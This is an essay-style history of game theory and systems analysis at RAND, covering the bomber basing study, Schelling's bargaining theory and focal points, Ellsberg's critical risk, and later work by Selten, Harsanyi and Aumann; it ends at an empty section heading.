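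The team wanted to keep a large network of overseas bases and change how the bombers used them. It rejected a force that depended entirely on tankers as too expensive. In a letter printed by Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases*, Wohlstetter insisted that he considered overseas bases "indispensable". Later accounts have simplified the recommendation, such as Builder's, which describes it as moving the bombers back and relying more on long-range aircraft and tankers.

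The solution was also short-lived. The bombers in the United States were safe only if they had time to take off, and a ballistic missile would give almost no warning. Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954), in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, concluded that the defences planned for the 1950s would be "entirely ineffective" against such a missile. RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950s and 1960s* (1956) recommended 50 measures to give the bombers more warning, get more of them into the air and help the force recover after an attack. Digby credits this work with a lasting change in 1960, when Harry Rowen, one of Wohlstetter's team, argued for putting the Atlas missile in an underground silo instead of on an exposed launcher.

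### How much game theory was in it?

The basing team knew about game theory because Edward Quade, who had worked out the duel with slow-moving shells, advised it on method. The nearly 40-page summary of the team's report mentions "random strategy" once, in a list of ways to keep the Soviet Union from finding bombers on the refuelling bases.

Game theory can explain that advice. Suppose there are 80 refuelling bases, all alike, and the enemy can bomb 20 of them at once. If the bombers choose their bases at random, the enemy will catch on average a quarter of those on the ground, whichever 20 bases he picks. If only a tenth of the force is on the ground overseas, the average loss is 2.5 per cent of the force. This is the minimax solution of a simple zero-sum game, but a planner could reach it without the theorem. The calculation also leaves out how much the loss can vary. If all the bombers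 on the ground are on one base picked at random, the average loss is the same, but there is a one in four chance of losing them all.

The team's main conclusion needed even less theory. Refuelling on the ground was cheapest against both the small and the large Soviet attack, which made it a dominant choice across the cases the team tested. Wohlstetter's numbers could be badly wrong without changing the ranking, whereas in the games of nuclear deterrence a small change in one payoff could reverse the advice.

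The team also tried to make its guesses favour the systems it was going to reject. It ignored the bombers that would be lost while refuelling several times in the air. It let the weaker systems hold some bombers back to save money. Air Force doctrine was to send nearly all of them, which would have made these systems look worse. The team assumed strong Soviet defences around the targets, and showed that weaker defences would further hurt the case for tankers. A sceptical general could reject any of these estimates and still reach the same conclusion.

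RAND's analysts habitually expected the enemy to respond, and they came closest to real game theory in their analysis of Soviet fighters. If the American bombers all came over the Arctic, the Soviet Union could move its fighters north to meet them. If they could come from any side, it would have to spread its fighters out. The team calculated costs against both an even spread of fighters and a concentration in the north. It showed that the systems with few routes did worse when the Soviet Union adapted, and noted that the Soviet Union could adapt further, but it did not solve for the best positions for both sides, as a game theorist would have.

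It applied similar reasoning to an American attack on Soviet bombers. If the United States could protect its own force with warning, evacuation and alternative airfields, the Soviet Union could probably do the same. The Air Force would also know less about Soviet airfields than the Soviets knew about American ones. Destroying the Soviet bombers first would therefore be much harder than it sounded. This undercuts the assumption in the deterrence games that the attacker could destroy most of the enemy's force on the ground, which made a first strike tempting.

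The team also wanted bombers to evacuate automatically when the number of unknown aircraft on American radar passed a statistical limit, even if that happened by mistake two or three times a year. It wanted the Air Force to separate the plan for escaping from the plan for attacking. The stated reason was to save the force, but the separation would also make false alarms safer, because a bomber that took off by mistake would circle and come home. In Schelling's model, published several years later, false alarms are dangerous because they lead to an attack.

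The basing study had a limit that game theory would not have removed. Wohlstetter and his colleagues compared the cost of destroying targets once a war had begun, and did not estimate how likely each system was to prevent the war. A force that could survive an attack was a better deterrent, but that argument depends on what Soviet leaders believed, and the team had no figures for that.

### Having people play the enemy

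Some RAND staff played games of a different kind from the start. Digby recalls that Olaf Helmer, a mathematician, organised sessions of Kriegspiel, a form of chess in which neither player can see the other's pieces. After the Korean War, Paxson, who had earlier tried to compute a bombing campaign, turned to war games played mostly by hand, in which people decided what each side would do. His Project Sierra examined imaginary wars in Thailand, Burma, Formosa, Korea and Indochina. Quade and several retired officers took part.

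Herbert Goldhamer and Hans Speier, two social scientists at RAND, did the same for politics. In their games, people played governments and responded to one another's moves, so the players supplied the motives and guesses that a game theorist has to write into a payoff table. In *Some Observations on Political Gaming* (1959), they claimed that the method was useful for education, for testing a strategy before it was used, and for finding problems that needed more research. They also listed variations that they thought a thorough trial of the method should include.

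The claim about testing strategies is the weakest of the three. A political game shows one way a crisis might go, but different players might produce another, and nobody can rerun a real crisis to find out which was right. For *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* (1964), Averch and Lavin ran three games about imaginary European crises set in the late 1960s, hoping to find common patterns of action and infer what forces a government would need. They ended up examining the method too, including how a game's structure affected the players' decisions and how the growth of violence in the games compared with that in real crises. Their concern resembles Nash's objection to the prisoner's dilemma experiment, that the way an experimenter sets up a game partly determines what people do in it.

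RAND had firmer evidence from an experiment in a former pool hall in Santa Monica. In the 1950s its psychologists built a copy of an air defence centre there and brought in real crews to run it. Marks on computer printouts stood for aircraft on radar, and the staff tried every trick they could think of to sneak enemy planes through. After each exercise the crews discussed their failures. Milton Weiner, a RAND analyst, writes in the anniversary volume that they learned to handle air traffic far more complex than any they could meet in reality. The Air Force spread the training to all its air defence centres. The researchers could measure whether the crews improved, which nobody could do for a duel between imaginary aircraft or an imaginary meeting of governments.

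### What RAND's people thought of game theory

The people who worked on game theory at RAND differed mostly in how much value they saw in it. By 1952 Flood doubted that it could deal with real situations, and Milnor came to share his doubt. Williams in 1954 and Dalkey in 1964 were more hopeful, though mostly about its future.

The work of other RAND analysts suggests that they valued game theory as training but used systems analysis in practice. INFORMS credits Herman Kahn, a RAND physicist, with helping Williams to popularise the simpler parts of game theory. Kahn and Irving Mann set out a broader approach in *Techniques of Systems Analysis* (Kahn and Mann, 1957). Quade became RAND's chief teacher of systems analysis and helped to run a five-day course for officers and officials in 1955 and 1959. *Analysis for military decisions* (Quade, 2000) reprints the course lectures, which use the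 basing study as a case history. The lectures' stated purpose was to teach decision-makers the weaknesses and possible abuses of analysis.

Charles Hitch, RAND's leading economist, carried the method into government. Robert McNamara read *The Economics of Defense in the Nuclear Age*, which Hitch wrote with Roland McKean, just before he became secretary of defence in 1961. He then brought Hitch, Rowen and Alain Enthoven into the Pentagon. The book argued that defence planners should think about scarce resources as economists do, and its influence came through budgets and cost comparisons. Digby thought RAND's advice carried weight because its analysts had looked closely at engines, radio signals and the strength of buildings. Game-theory solutions to duels used much less of this kind of detail.

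Systems analysis kept one weakness of game theory. Paul Davis, a RAND scientist, writes in the 1996 volume that its users tended to assume that the Soviet Union thought as they did and would make the economically best choice. Andrew Marshall, a RAND analyst, developed an alternative, which Goldhamer also worked on, that studied how Soviet leaders actually reasoned and what habits they had. The assumption was less of a risk for the basing study, whose preferred system did well against both small and large attacks, than for a study whose answer depended on the enemy's best move.

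Fred Kaplan, a journalist who published a history of the nuclear strategists in 1983, made a broader criticism. *Realistically imagining the unimaginable* (Li, 2018), an undergraduate thesis at Columbia University, summarises his view that they relied too much on quantitative analysis with too little data. This is fair for calculations of how a nuclear war would go, whichever method produced them. It is less fair to the basing study, because much of its evidence consisted of figures for fuel, distance and construction that the Air Force could check.

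Formal game theory survived at RAND in its original area of interest, air warfare. When Berkovitz and Dresher solved their game of tactical air war in 1959, they also discussed what the solution might mean for war games with human players. In the 1980s Richard Hillestad built a computer model to find the best air tactics for both sides in a simulated campaign. NATO commanders used it to argue about how to divide their aircraft, the question Berkovitz and Dresher had studied. RAND analysts using this kind of campaign analysis concluded, contrary to existing doctrine, that tactical aircraft should mainly support the troops after winning control of the air.

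The main ideas about nuclear deterrence came from political scientists who argued in words, without payoff tables. Bernard Brodie wrote in 1946, five years before he joined RAND, that atomic weapons were useful for threatening an enemy rather than for attacking one. William Kaufmann, who also later worked at RAND, wrote in 1954 that for a threat to be believable, the enemy must think that the country can carry it out, that he would then lose more than he could gain, and that the country really would do it.

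When Thomas Schelling sent Brodie an early copy of an essay on bargaining and limited war, Brodie replied that he had covered many of the same issues several years earlier, according to Military Strategy Magazine's *On Schelling and the Fallacy of Positive Doctrines*. The two men became friends and frankly criticized each other's drafts. By 1958 Schelling had connected his ideas to game theory and was calling for a complete "reorientation" of the field.

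## What did Schelling's bargaining theory keep from game theory, and what did it drop?

Schelling was an economist who came to strategy through negotiation. He had helped to run the Marshall Plan, the American programme of aid to post-war Europe, and had then worked on foreign aid at the White House. According to Sent's *Some Like it Cold* (2006), he became an adjunct fellow at RAND in 1956, spent the summer of 1957 there, and joined the full-time senior staff only for 1958–59, which he considered the most productive year of his career. Otherwise he taught at Yale and then Harvard. Two central chapters of *The Strategy of Conflict*, on bargaining and on limited war, had already appeared as journal articles in June 1956 and March 1957, so he had several of his main ideas before he joined the staff.

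### What he kept

Schelling kept the core of game theory, which is that each player's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. He also kept small payoff tables and players who calculate. He thought that assuming leaders calculate coolly made it easier to build a theory, though he didn't believe that real leaders always do. One could then compare the theory's results with real behaviour, and they might turn out to be "a good approximation of reality or a caricature".

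Schelling's first change was to stop treating the zero-sum game as the central case. In a famous example, Sherlock Holmes and his enemy Moriarty are on separate trains, and each must decide whether to get off at the next station without knowing what the other will do. The game is zero-sum if Moriarty wins when they choose the same station and Holmes wins when they choose different ones. If instead both win a prize for choosing the same station, their interests are identical, but each still has to guess what the other will do. In a third version, they again win only if they choose the same station, but Holmes gains more at one station and Moriarty at the other. Schelling called games like the third *mixed-motive games* because the players' interests partly conflict and partly agree, and he thought most wars, strikes and negotiations were of this kind.

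Theorists had mostly taken the methods that worked for zero-sum games and applied them to everything else. Schelling treated the zero-sum game as one extreme and pure coordination as the other, because the two call for opposite behaviour. In a zero-sum game a player benefits from being unpredictable, as Blue did in Williams's story of the two bombers. But if Holmes and Moriarty want to meet, choosing where to go by tossing a coin gives them only an even chance, and each does better by being easy to predict. Threats and promises are often the most important moves in mixed-motive games, which lie between the two extremes, but they have no place in a zero-sum game, because a player can safely ignore anything the enemy wants him to believe.

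### Why losing options can help

Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller, who knows this, would accept $16,000 rather than lose the sale. Any price in between suits both of them better than no sale, so the payoffs don't determine the price, just as they didn't for Flood's used car. Schelling's buyer gets his way by making a bet. He signs an enforceable contract with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house, and he shows the contract to the seller. These are the buyer's gains:

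| Price | Without the bet | With the bet |
|---|---|---|
| **$16,000** | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| **$18,000** | $2,000 | −$3,000 |
| **$19,000** | $1,000 | −$4,000 |
| **No sale** | 0 | 0 |

The bet lowers some of the buyer's payoffs and raises none. But the seller can see that the buyer would rather walk away than pay more than $16,000, so he sells at that price. A player in a game can gain by making one of its own options worse because the other player responds to the change. In decision theory, a rational agent has nothing to gain by doing this, since it could decline that option anyway.

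The bet is a *commitment*, a step that binds a player to an action it would otherwise have reason to abandon. It leaves the other player with the last chance to avoid a loss to both. If one driver is going too fast to stop and another sees this, the second has to give way. Schelling found the same logic in the secret ballot. A voter who can't prove how he voted is safe from intimidation, because anyone who threatened him couldn't find out whether he had obeyed. Union leaders commit themselves when they persuade their members that the company can afford a wage of $2. The company then knows that the leaders couldn't settle for $1.60 even if they wanted to.

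Schelling recognised that commitments can also fail. The seller may commit first, to $19,000. If both commit before either hears what the other has done, there is no sale. The seller can also offer the third person a small sum to cancel the bet. The third person should accept, because he earns nothing from the bet if the house sells for $16,000.

Governments face larger risks when they commit themselves. Jervis (2016), in *Thomas C. Schelling*, a reminiscence by a political scientist whose career Schelling helped to start, points out that the tactic is dangerous because it makes backing down more damaging, so two governments that have both committed themselves will collide. He also notes that there is still no systematic research on how often leaders use it, and that they naturally prefer to keep their options open. Some commitments are weaker than they sound. When the Soviet leader Nikita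 Khrushchev met Kennedy in Vienna, he claimed to be bound by his promise to make a separate peace with East Germany and force the Western powers out of Berlin, but he backed off after the Cuban missile crisis.

### Where two people would meet

When neither player can commit, they need another way to settle on one of several equilibria. Schelling thought that they often use details that theorists leave out of the payoff table. He gave about forty people, whom he called an "unscientific sample", a set of puzzles in which each person had to give the same answer as others without communicating with them.

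| Puzzle | Most common answer | How many gave it |
|---|---|---|
| **Name heads or tails** | Heads | 36 of 42 |
| **Tick one of sixteen squares** | Top left corner | 24 of 41 |
| **Divide $100 into two piles** | $50 and $50 | 36 of 41 |
| **Choose a place to meet in New York** | Grand Central Station | More than half |
| **Choose a time to meet there** | Noon | Nearly all |
| **Write any positive number** | 1 | Two in five |
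| **Name an amount of money** | $1,000,000 | 12 of 41 |

Two people drawn from Schelling's sample would have matched on the top left corner alone about one time in three, compared with one time in sixteen for two people who each ticked a square at random.

Each of these answers is a *focal point*, an outcome that players settle on without talking because each expects the other to notice it. Finding one is different from guessing what most people like. People asked for a number tend to choose 3, 7, 13, 100 or 1. When they had to match one another, they most often chose 1, probably because many numbers are favourites but only one of them is the smallest.

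Focal points also helped people coordinate when their interests conflicted. In one puzzle, players A and B each chose heads or tails. If both chose heads, A won $3 and B $2. If both chose tails, A won $2 and B $3. If they chose differently, neither won anything. Heads was the choice of 16 of the 22 people in A's position and 15 of the 22 in B's position, even though B would have won more if both had chosen tails.

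Nash's theory can't explain this from the payoffs. The game has one equilibrium in which both players choose heads and another in which both choose tails, and without the names "heads" and "tails" the two are mirror images. If the names are ignored and the players are treated alike, the only equilibrium left to recommend is a third, in which A chooses heads three times in five and B two times in five. Each then wins $1.20 on average. If all of Schelling's A's had played all of his B's, the A's would have averaged $1.66 and the B's $1.25. Even the B's, whom the names put at a disadvantage, would have done 5 cents better than in the third equilibrium.

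Schelling wanted theorists to drop this assumption of symmetry. Nash had used it in his 1950 theory of bargaining, which deduces from a few axioms how two rational players would divide a gain. One axiom is that if the possible payoffs are symmetric between the two players, the solution must give them equal payoffs.

Another puzzle shows what the axiom can miss. A has an income of $100 and B has $150, and together they owe $25 in tax. Each writes down a share without talking to the other. If the shares add up to at least $25, each pays what he wrote. If they don't, each pays the full $25. In money terms, this is the same as each paying $25 and then dividing a refund of $25, so a symmetrical solution would be $12.50 each. But 7 of the 10 people playing A offered $10 and 5 of the 6 playing B offered $15, in proportion to their incomes.

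A defender of Nash could reply that a dollar is worth more to the poorer player, so the payoffs are not alike. In another version, Schelling cluttered the puzzle with facts about family size and spending habits, and most people went back to an equal split. The extra facts could have changed what a dollar was worth to each player, but they are unlikely to have brought both players back to exactly half. The incomes probably mattered in the first version because they stood out.

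Without symmetry and abstraction, nobody can prove which outcome will be focal. Schelling accepted this, writing that this part of game theory "is inherently dependent on empirical evidence". He thought his respondents may have chosen Grand Central because he found them in New Haven, Connecticut, where people know the station as the end of their train line. Focal points are usually easy to explain afterwards but hard to predict with confidence, which makes the idea difficult to refute.

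Schelling also believed that focal points influence bargains where people can talk. Long negotiations over complicated formulas often end in something crude, such as equal shares or a round number. The countries that paid for UNRRA, the United Nations relief agency of the 1940s, settled on a contribution of 1 per cent of national product. The evidence is weaker than in the puzzles, because these outcomes have other explanations. The United States had wanted 1 per cent, and an equal split may simply seem fair.

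### Limits without an agreement

Schelling used focal points to explain how enemies can limit a war when they can't or won't negotiate. He called this *tacit bargaining*, in which each side watches what the other does and takes it as an offer or a refusal. His first example was poison gas, which the main armies in Europe did not use against each other in the Second World War. A rule allowing gas only for defenders, or only against soldiers, might have made more sense. But each side would have had to guess which such rule the other had in mind, and "no gas" was the only rule that neither could misunderstand.

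The Korean War seemed to Schelling to fit the same pattern. The peninsula had water on three sides and a river along most of its northern border, which gave the combatants an obvious boundary for the fighting. The Americans used no atomic weapons, and Schelling thought a limit on their size would have been much harder to establish, because no size stands out except zero. The 38th parallel also seemed to him a powerful focus for a stalemate.

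Schelling argued that a limit should differ from the alternatives in kind and not just in degree, and that a government may have to accept one that favours the enemy because it is the only one both sides will recognise. He also thought it could help to name a limit in advance, even if the enemy refuses to discuss it. If one of two parachutists says before the jump that he would head for the highest hill, both will probably go there when they get separated, even if the other thought the remark silly.

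This theory's weakness is that it does not show how likely a war is to stay limited. Schelling admitted that the two facts about gas and Korea were more persuasive on that question than all his analysis. An article in Military Strategy Magazine objects that both sides in Korea treated the return of prisoners as an issue on which they could not compromise. It concludes that a theory of war must allow for zero-sum disputes inside a conflict that is not zero-sum. Schelling's mixed-motive game can include such a dispute, so the objection does not refute his theory. But the Korean case shows that two sides can agree on where and how to fight and still be unable to agree on how to stop.

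Schelling expected experiments to teach more about such bargaining than axioms could. He designed a game in which two players, each with a map of the United States, start with 100 chips and place five per turn on the states they want. If both put chips on the same state, the chips cancel out. At the end, each player gets a dollar for every surviving chip and a prize for the states he holds. Neither knows how much the other values each state. The players can't talk, so they have to use their chips to propose a border, reject one or punish an intrusion. Each player's reward depends on his own total, not on beating the other.

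### When does a threat deter?

A country's threat to fight back is easy to believe if it would want to fight anyway, but harder to believe if carrying out the threat would hurt the country itself, as when it threatens to answer a small attack with nuclear war. Schelling pointed out that the country has no reason to carry out such a threat, either before the attack or after it, so it needs some form of commitment to make the threat believable.

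Ellsberg looked at the problem from the victim's side in March 1959, in a series of public lectures in Boston on "The Art of Coercion". He treated the victim of a threat as someone who is deciding whether to gamble. Suppose that defying the threat and escaping punishment is worth 10 to the victim, complying is worth 0, and suffering the punishment is worth −90. If the victim thinks the chance of punishment is r, defying is worth on average

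10(1 − r) − 90r = 10 − 100r.

This is less than 0, the value of complying, when r is above 10 per cent. Ellsberg called this dividing point the *critical risk*. Its general form is

critical risk = (value of defying unpunished − value of complying) ÷ (value of defying unpunished − value of being punished),

which is 10 ÷ 100 here. The threat therefore works even if the victim thinks it is almost certainly a bluff, as long as he gives it more than one chance in ten of being real. As O'Neill observed of Ellsberg's early work on deterrence, this is decision theory. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, applied the same method to a country that must decide whether to strike first or wait. In the first nuclear game between countries A and B, the limit of one half on A's fear of attack was a critical risk of this kind.

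The arithmetic is simple, but the answer depends heavily on the numbers:

| Victim | Defies unpunished | Complies | Suffers the punishment | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original case** | 10 | 0 | −90 | 10% |
| **Minds the punishment less** | 10 | 0 | −30 | 25% |
| **Would have to give up something valuable** | 10 | −50 | −90 | 60% |
| **Sees a 5% chance of punishment even if he complies** | 10 | −4.5 | −90 | 14.5% |

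The third row explains why it may be harder to make an enemy give something up than to stop him from taking it. Schelling later called making him give it up "compellence", to distinguish it from deterrence. The last row reflects Schelling's point that a threat needs a promise to go with it, because a victim who expects punishment whatever he does has no reason to comply.

The formula also doesn't explain how to raise the victim's estimate of r. Ellsberg's *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), the published version of his opening lecture, lists four ways. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably to the threat, stake something he will lose if he backs down, make the victim unsure what a rational person would do, or seem irrational or, like Hitler, actually be irrational. Ellsberg concluded that, because payoffs and risks are subjective, successful blackmail is "not within the scope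 of logic: it is an art".

Ellsberg himself later raised a further problem in "Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms" (1961). He pointed out that many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour wins. No single estimate of the odds in the second urn can explain this, because if the chance of red is below one half, the chance of black must be above it. A government that faces an unclear threat may likewise have no definite estimate of the risk, r, to compare with its critical risk.

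### Leaving something to chance

It is hard to convince an enemy that there is even a small chance you would punish it by deliberately starting a nuclear war. By the 1950s American leaders expected that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy American cities, so they had to explain why the United States would risk those cities to defend its allies. Jervis describes Schelling's answer, "the threat that leaves something to chance". A government can raise the risk that events will get out of hand without ever deciding to start an all-out war. A conventional war in Europe, even one that the United States was losing, would carry a serious risk of escalating by accident. That risk could deter Soviet leaders who believed they would win if the war stayed under control.

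Schelling called a crisis of this kind a competition in risk-taking, and Ellsberg's method shows how one might go. Suppose the attacker has the payoffs of the original case, and the defender loses 20 by giving way, 90 in an all-out war, and nothing if the attacker gives way. Each side's limit is the highest risk of war it would run in order to win. The attacker's is 10 per cent, as before, and the defender's is 20 ÷ 90, or about 22 per cent. If the defender can raise the risk to 15 per cent, it will still want to stand firm and the attacker will want to back down. The defender wins because it has more to lose by giving way, although it would never choose to start the war.

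This only works if the attacker understands the situation. If he wrongly expects the defender to give way first, he may stay in when the risk of war is 15 per cent, and about one such crisis in seven would end in war. Each side also has a reason to exaggerate the risk it will accept. In Schelling's model of surprise attack, the chance of accidental war was a danger that both sides should make sacrifices to reduce, but here it is a source of bargaining power.

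### Schelling's verdicts on game theory

In 1960 Schelling wrote that game theory had been extremely helpful in stating problems and clarifying concepts, but that its promise in international strategy was "so far unfulfilled". He thought its practitioners worked at too abstract a level to deal with a problem like deterrence. He blamed social scientists for being too willing to treat the theory of strategy as nothing but a branch of mathematics, and did not blame the mathematics itself.

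Schelling had hoped that game theorists would turn to applications, but in the preface to the 1980 edition he wrote that he now thought this hope mistaken. With a few exceptions, including Raiffa and Shubik, they had tended to stay "at the mathematical frontier". Journals for policy makers rarely used even the most elementary theory. A few years earlier, an editor had made him remove some two-by-two tables from an article on arms control so that they would not intimidate readers, and had preferred a more awkward description in words.

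Sent reports that Shubik and others criticised Schelling for not properly understanding or applying the central theorems of game theory. The economist Avinash Dixit defended him as precise and logically rigorous without being openly mathematical. Both descriptions seem fair. Commitment, focal points and critical risk all require payoffs and reasoning from both sides' positions, but none requires a theorem. The theorems available in the 1950s also gave little guidance on how players choose among equilibria, which was the problem Schelling cared about most.

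It is harder to judge whether Schelling could have reached these ideas without game theory. Hedley Bull, a scholar of international relations, claimed that he could have. Jervis recalls that this annoyed Schelling, who complained, "How could Hedley know how I arrived at my ideas?" Yet Schelling also praised Jervis for leaving game theory out of a study of American nuclear strategy.

### Did his ideas shape policy?

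Schelling had access to the people who made policy. In 1961, when the Soviet Union was pressing the West over Berlin, he wrote a paper that refined his ideas about risk, and McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, put it in President Kennedy's weekend reading. Jervis writes that the government had been thinking about the crisis in all-or-nothing terms and that its policy soon changed, but that nobody can know whether the paper was the cause. He is more confident that the ideas of Schelling and his colleagues, and their close contacts with officials, moved American policy from disarmament, which aims at smaller numbers of weapons, to arms control, which aims at stability. Enthoven, who went from RAND to a senior post in the Pentagon, credited Schelling with many insights into what makes threats credible, and associated him with sharp distinctions such as the one between nuclear and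 non-nuclear weapons.

Schelling's role in the Vietnam War is disputed. In an article that HNN reprinted, Fred Kaplan claimed that Schelling played a "crucial role" in the strategies of "controlled escalation" and "punitive bombing" there. According to Sent, who draws on Kaplan, John McNaughton asked Schelling what kind of bombing campaign would make North Vietnam understand American signals and respond to them. McNaughton was a friend of Schelling's from the Marshall Plan and one of McNamara's closest advisers on the war. Schelling had trouble finding a plausible answer, and advised that the bombing should not last more than a few weeks. The campaign, Operation Rolling Thunder, began in March 1965 and lasted until 31 October 1968.

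This story weakens the claim that Schelling designed the campaign, because he had no clear plan to offer and the government ignored the one piece of advice he gave. Jervis adds that the government limited the bombing mainly because it feared Chinese intervention and the reaction abroad. Declassified records also show that President Johnson lacked confidence in victory and thought about the war in cruder terms than Schelling did. Military Strategy Magazine presumes that Schelling's theories shaped McNaughton's expectations of the campaign, but says that the full extent of his involvement is unclear and that his biographer Robert Dodge vigorously disputes Kaplan's account. Schelling later denied that his theories had directly influenced American policy in the Cold War.

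Critical risk may help to explain why the bombing failed, whoever inspired it. Ellsberg (1970), in *"Coercive Diplomacy" in the Light of Vietnam*, a paper for a private discussion group, described the American aim in 1964 as compelling North Vietnam to "stop doing what she was doing", meaning its guidance and support of the insurgency in the South. Schelling later said of the Viet Cong insurgents that the Americans had wanted to show that America could tolerate more pain, "but they weren't rational". Holding out doesn't show that they were irrational. If complying is worth −85 to a government and suffering the punishment is worth −90, its critical risk in Ellsberg's example is 95 per cent. Such a government can rationally hold out as long as it sees more than a one-in-twenty chance of escaping the punishment, and American officials had no reliable way to measure what giving up the South was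 worth to Hanoi.

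## Was the investment wasted?

The Air Force paid for RAND's mathematics in the hope of better strategy and got little. No documented tactic or weapon came from the duel models, and the best result for nuclear strategy was Schelling's small model of surprise attack. The benefit to science was much larger, but it came mostly after 1960 and mostly outside RAND, some of it from mathematicians trying to answer Schelling.

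### What the mathematicians took from Schelling

Most game theorists of the 1950s studied coalitions. They described a game by the total that each group of players could guarantee itself by working together, and asked how its members would divide that total. This description left out who moves first, what each player knows and whether anyone can make a promise stick. Schelling's examples depended on those details, and as the game theorist Roger Myerson points out in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009), none used a coalition model.

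Myerson argues that Schelling's book turned two theorists, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, towards Nash's approach a decade after Nash introduced it. Harsanyi responded to Schelling's criticism in a 1961 footnote, promising to extend his theory of bargaining to games without binding agreements. Selten wrote in 1964 that Schelling had raised important questions about commitment, which the theory of coalitions assumed away. In their 1988 book, they credited Schelling as the first to point out how much depends on whether a player can make a firm commitment.

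The crisis from Schelling's theory of risk-taking shows what Selten added. The attacker's payoff comes first:

| | Defender would give way | Defender would retaliate |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker attacks** | 10, −20 | −90, −90 |
| **Attacker holds back** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

This game has one equilibrium in which the attacker attacks and the defender gives way, and another in which the defender plans to retaliate and the attacker therefore holds back. The second meets Nash's definition because the defender never has to carry out the threat, so planning to retaliate doesn't reduce its payoff. Selten required that the strategies also form an equilibrium in every later part of the game, including parts that the players don't expect to reach. After an attack, the defender loses 20 by giving way and 90 by retaliating, so it will give way, and the second equilibrium fails Selten's test. Game theorists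 call an equilibrium that passes this test *subgame perfect*.

Selten's test generalizes the backward induction used in the hundred-round game. It also makes Schelling's idea of commitment precise. If the defender first takes a step that would make it lose 100 by giving way, it will prefer to retaliate, and the attacker will hold back. The house buyer's bet works the same way.

Harsanyi dealt with players who don't know each other's payoffs. In three articles of 1967–68, he supposed that chance first draws a *type* for each player, with known probabilities, and that each player learns only its own type. For example, say an attacker gains 10 if the defender gives way and loses 90 if the defender fights. If one defender in five would rather fight, an attack is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 90 = −10 on average, so the attacker holds back, even though four defenders in five would have given way.

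This is the same arithmetic as Ellsberg's critical risk, but the 20 per cent is now part of the game, and both sides reason from it. Theorists could therefore ask how a weak defender might behave to pass for a strong one. Kreps and his colleagues used this method in 1982 to explain why Alchian and Williams cooperated for so long. According to the Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech*, given when Harsanyi shared the economics prize with Nash and Selten in 1994, game theorists had regarded the difficulty he overcame as insurmountable. Its civilian example is a government that wants to deregulate a firm without knowing the firm's costs.

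Myerson's evidence is good but limited. He wrote the paper for a conference in Schelling's honour, and it rests largely on a few remarks by Harsanyi and Selten. These remarks show that both men read Schelling and took the problem of commitment from him, but not that nobody else would have raised it.

Harsanyi and Selten also resisted Schelling's other main idea, the focal point. Harsanyi wanted rational play to depend on payoffs alone, and the two looked for a rule that would select one equilibrium in every game. Schelling replied that any theorist could regard his own rule as self-enforcing in a world where everyone already accepted it.

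Myerson sides with Schelling here and uses focal points to explain property. Suppose two people can each claim an asset worth 99, and lose 1 each if both claim it. In one equilibrium the first person claims and the second defers, and in another the roles are reversed. If no custom determines who should defer, then in the only equilibrium that treats them alike, each claims the asset 99% of the time and gains nothing on average. A shared idea of ownership is therefore valuable even to two entirely selfish people.

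### The Geneva project

In the early 1960s Morgenstern and Harold Kuhn, a Princeton mathematician, founded a consulting firm called Mathematica. From 1964 it worked for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, first on inspections, in which one side looks for what the other may be hiding. In 1965 it began a larger project on the disarmament talks with the Soviet Union in Geneva. Harsanyi, Selten and two mathematicians from Jerusalem, Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, worked on it. Aumann, who later shared the 2005 Nobel prize with Schelling, described the project in *An Interview with Robert Aumann* (Hart, 2005).

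The talks were held repeatedly, so Aumann and Maschler modelled them as a repeated game. Neither government knew how many weapons the other had, and each proposal might give the other side a clue. Aumann's earlier theory of repeated games dealt with how a player's behaviour affects what others do later. The new theory, which Richard Stearns later helped develop, also had to deal with how that behaviour affects what others know.

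For example, suppose that in each round of talks Blue presses for one of two concessions, and Red prepares to refuse one of them. Only one concession is worth anything to Blue, and only Blue knows which. Blue gains 1 and Red loses 1 whenever Blue presses for the valuable concession and Red has prepared to refuse the other. Red sees what Blue presses for but not what Blue gains.

If Blue always presses for the valuable concession, it succeeds half the time in the first round. Red then knows which concession matters, and Blue gets nothing in later rounds. If Blue instead presses for one at random each round, ignoring what it knows, Red learns nothing and Blue gets a quarter per round on average.

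Using the secret a little doesn't work in the long run either. Suppose Blue presses for the valuable concession 60 per cent of the time, and Red knows that rate. After a hundred rounds, Red will typically have seen 60 demands for one concession and 40 for the other. The odds that the first is the valuable one are 1.5 to the power of 20, or more than 3,000 to 1.

Aumann and Maschler found a general answer for zero-sum games like this one. Let p be the probability that Red at first gives to one of the two possibilities, and u(p) the most that Blue can guarantee per round if it ignores its secret. In the example u(p) = p(1 − p), which is a quarter when p is one half. Over a long series of rounds, Blue can guarantee an average of

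cav u(p),

where cav u is the lowest curve that never passes below u and never bends upwards. Here u already has that shape, so Blue should keep its secret completely.

Sometimes the best course is to reveal part of a secret. Suppose two cases are equally likely, only Blue knows which is true, and these are the payoffs to Blue:

| | Red's move 1 | Red's move 2 | Red's move 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Case A, Blue's move 1** | 4 | 0 | 2 |
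| **Case A, Blue's move 2** | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| **Case B, Blue's move 1** | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| **Case B, Blue's move 2** | 0 | 4 | 2 |

If Blue reveals the case, Red plays move 2 in case A and move 1 in case B, and Blue gets 0. If Blue behaves identically in both cases, Red plays move 3, and Blue averages 0. But Blue can choose a move once, at random, and then keep to it. In case A it picks move 1 with probability three quarters, and in case B it picks move 2 with probability three quarters. If Red sees Blue settle on move 1, it will put the chance of case A at three quarters. Red's three moves then give Blue 3, 1 and 1 on average, so Blue gets at least 1. Blue also gets at least 1 if it settles on move 2.

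In the formula, u is 0 when p is one half and 1 when p is a quarter or three quarters. By leaking the right amount of information, Blue moves Red's belief to one of those two values.

Aumann summed up the theory by saying that in the long run "you cannot use information without revealing it". Hart added that when interests are not entirely opposed, a player may want to reveal its secret to the other side, and then has to find a way to be believed.

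### Did the negotiators use it?

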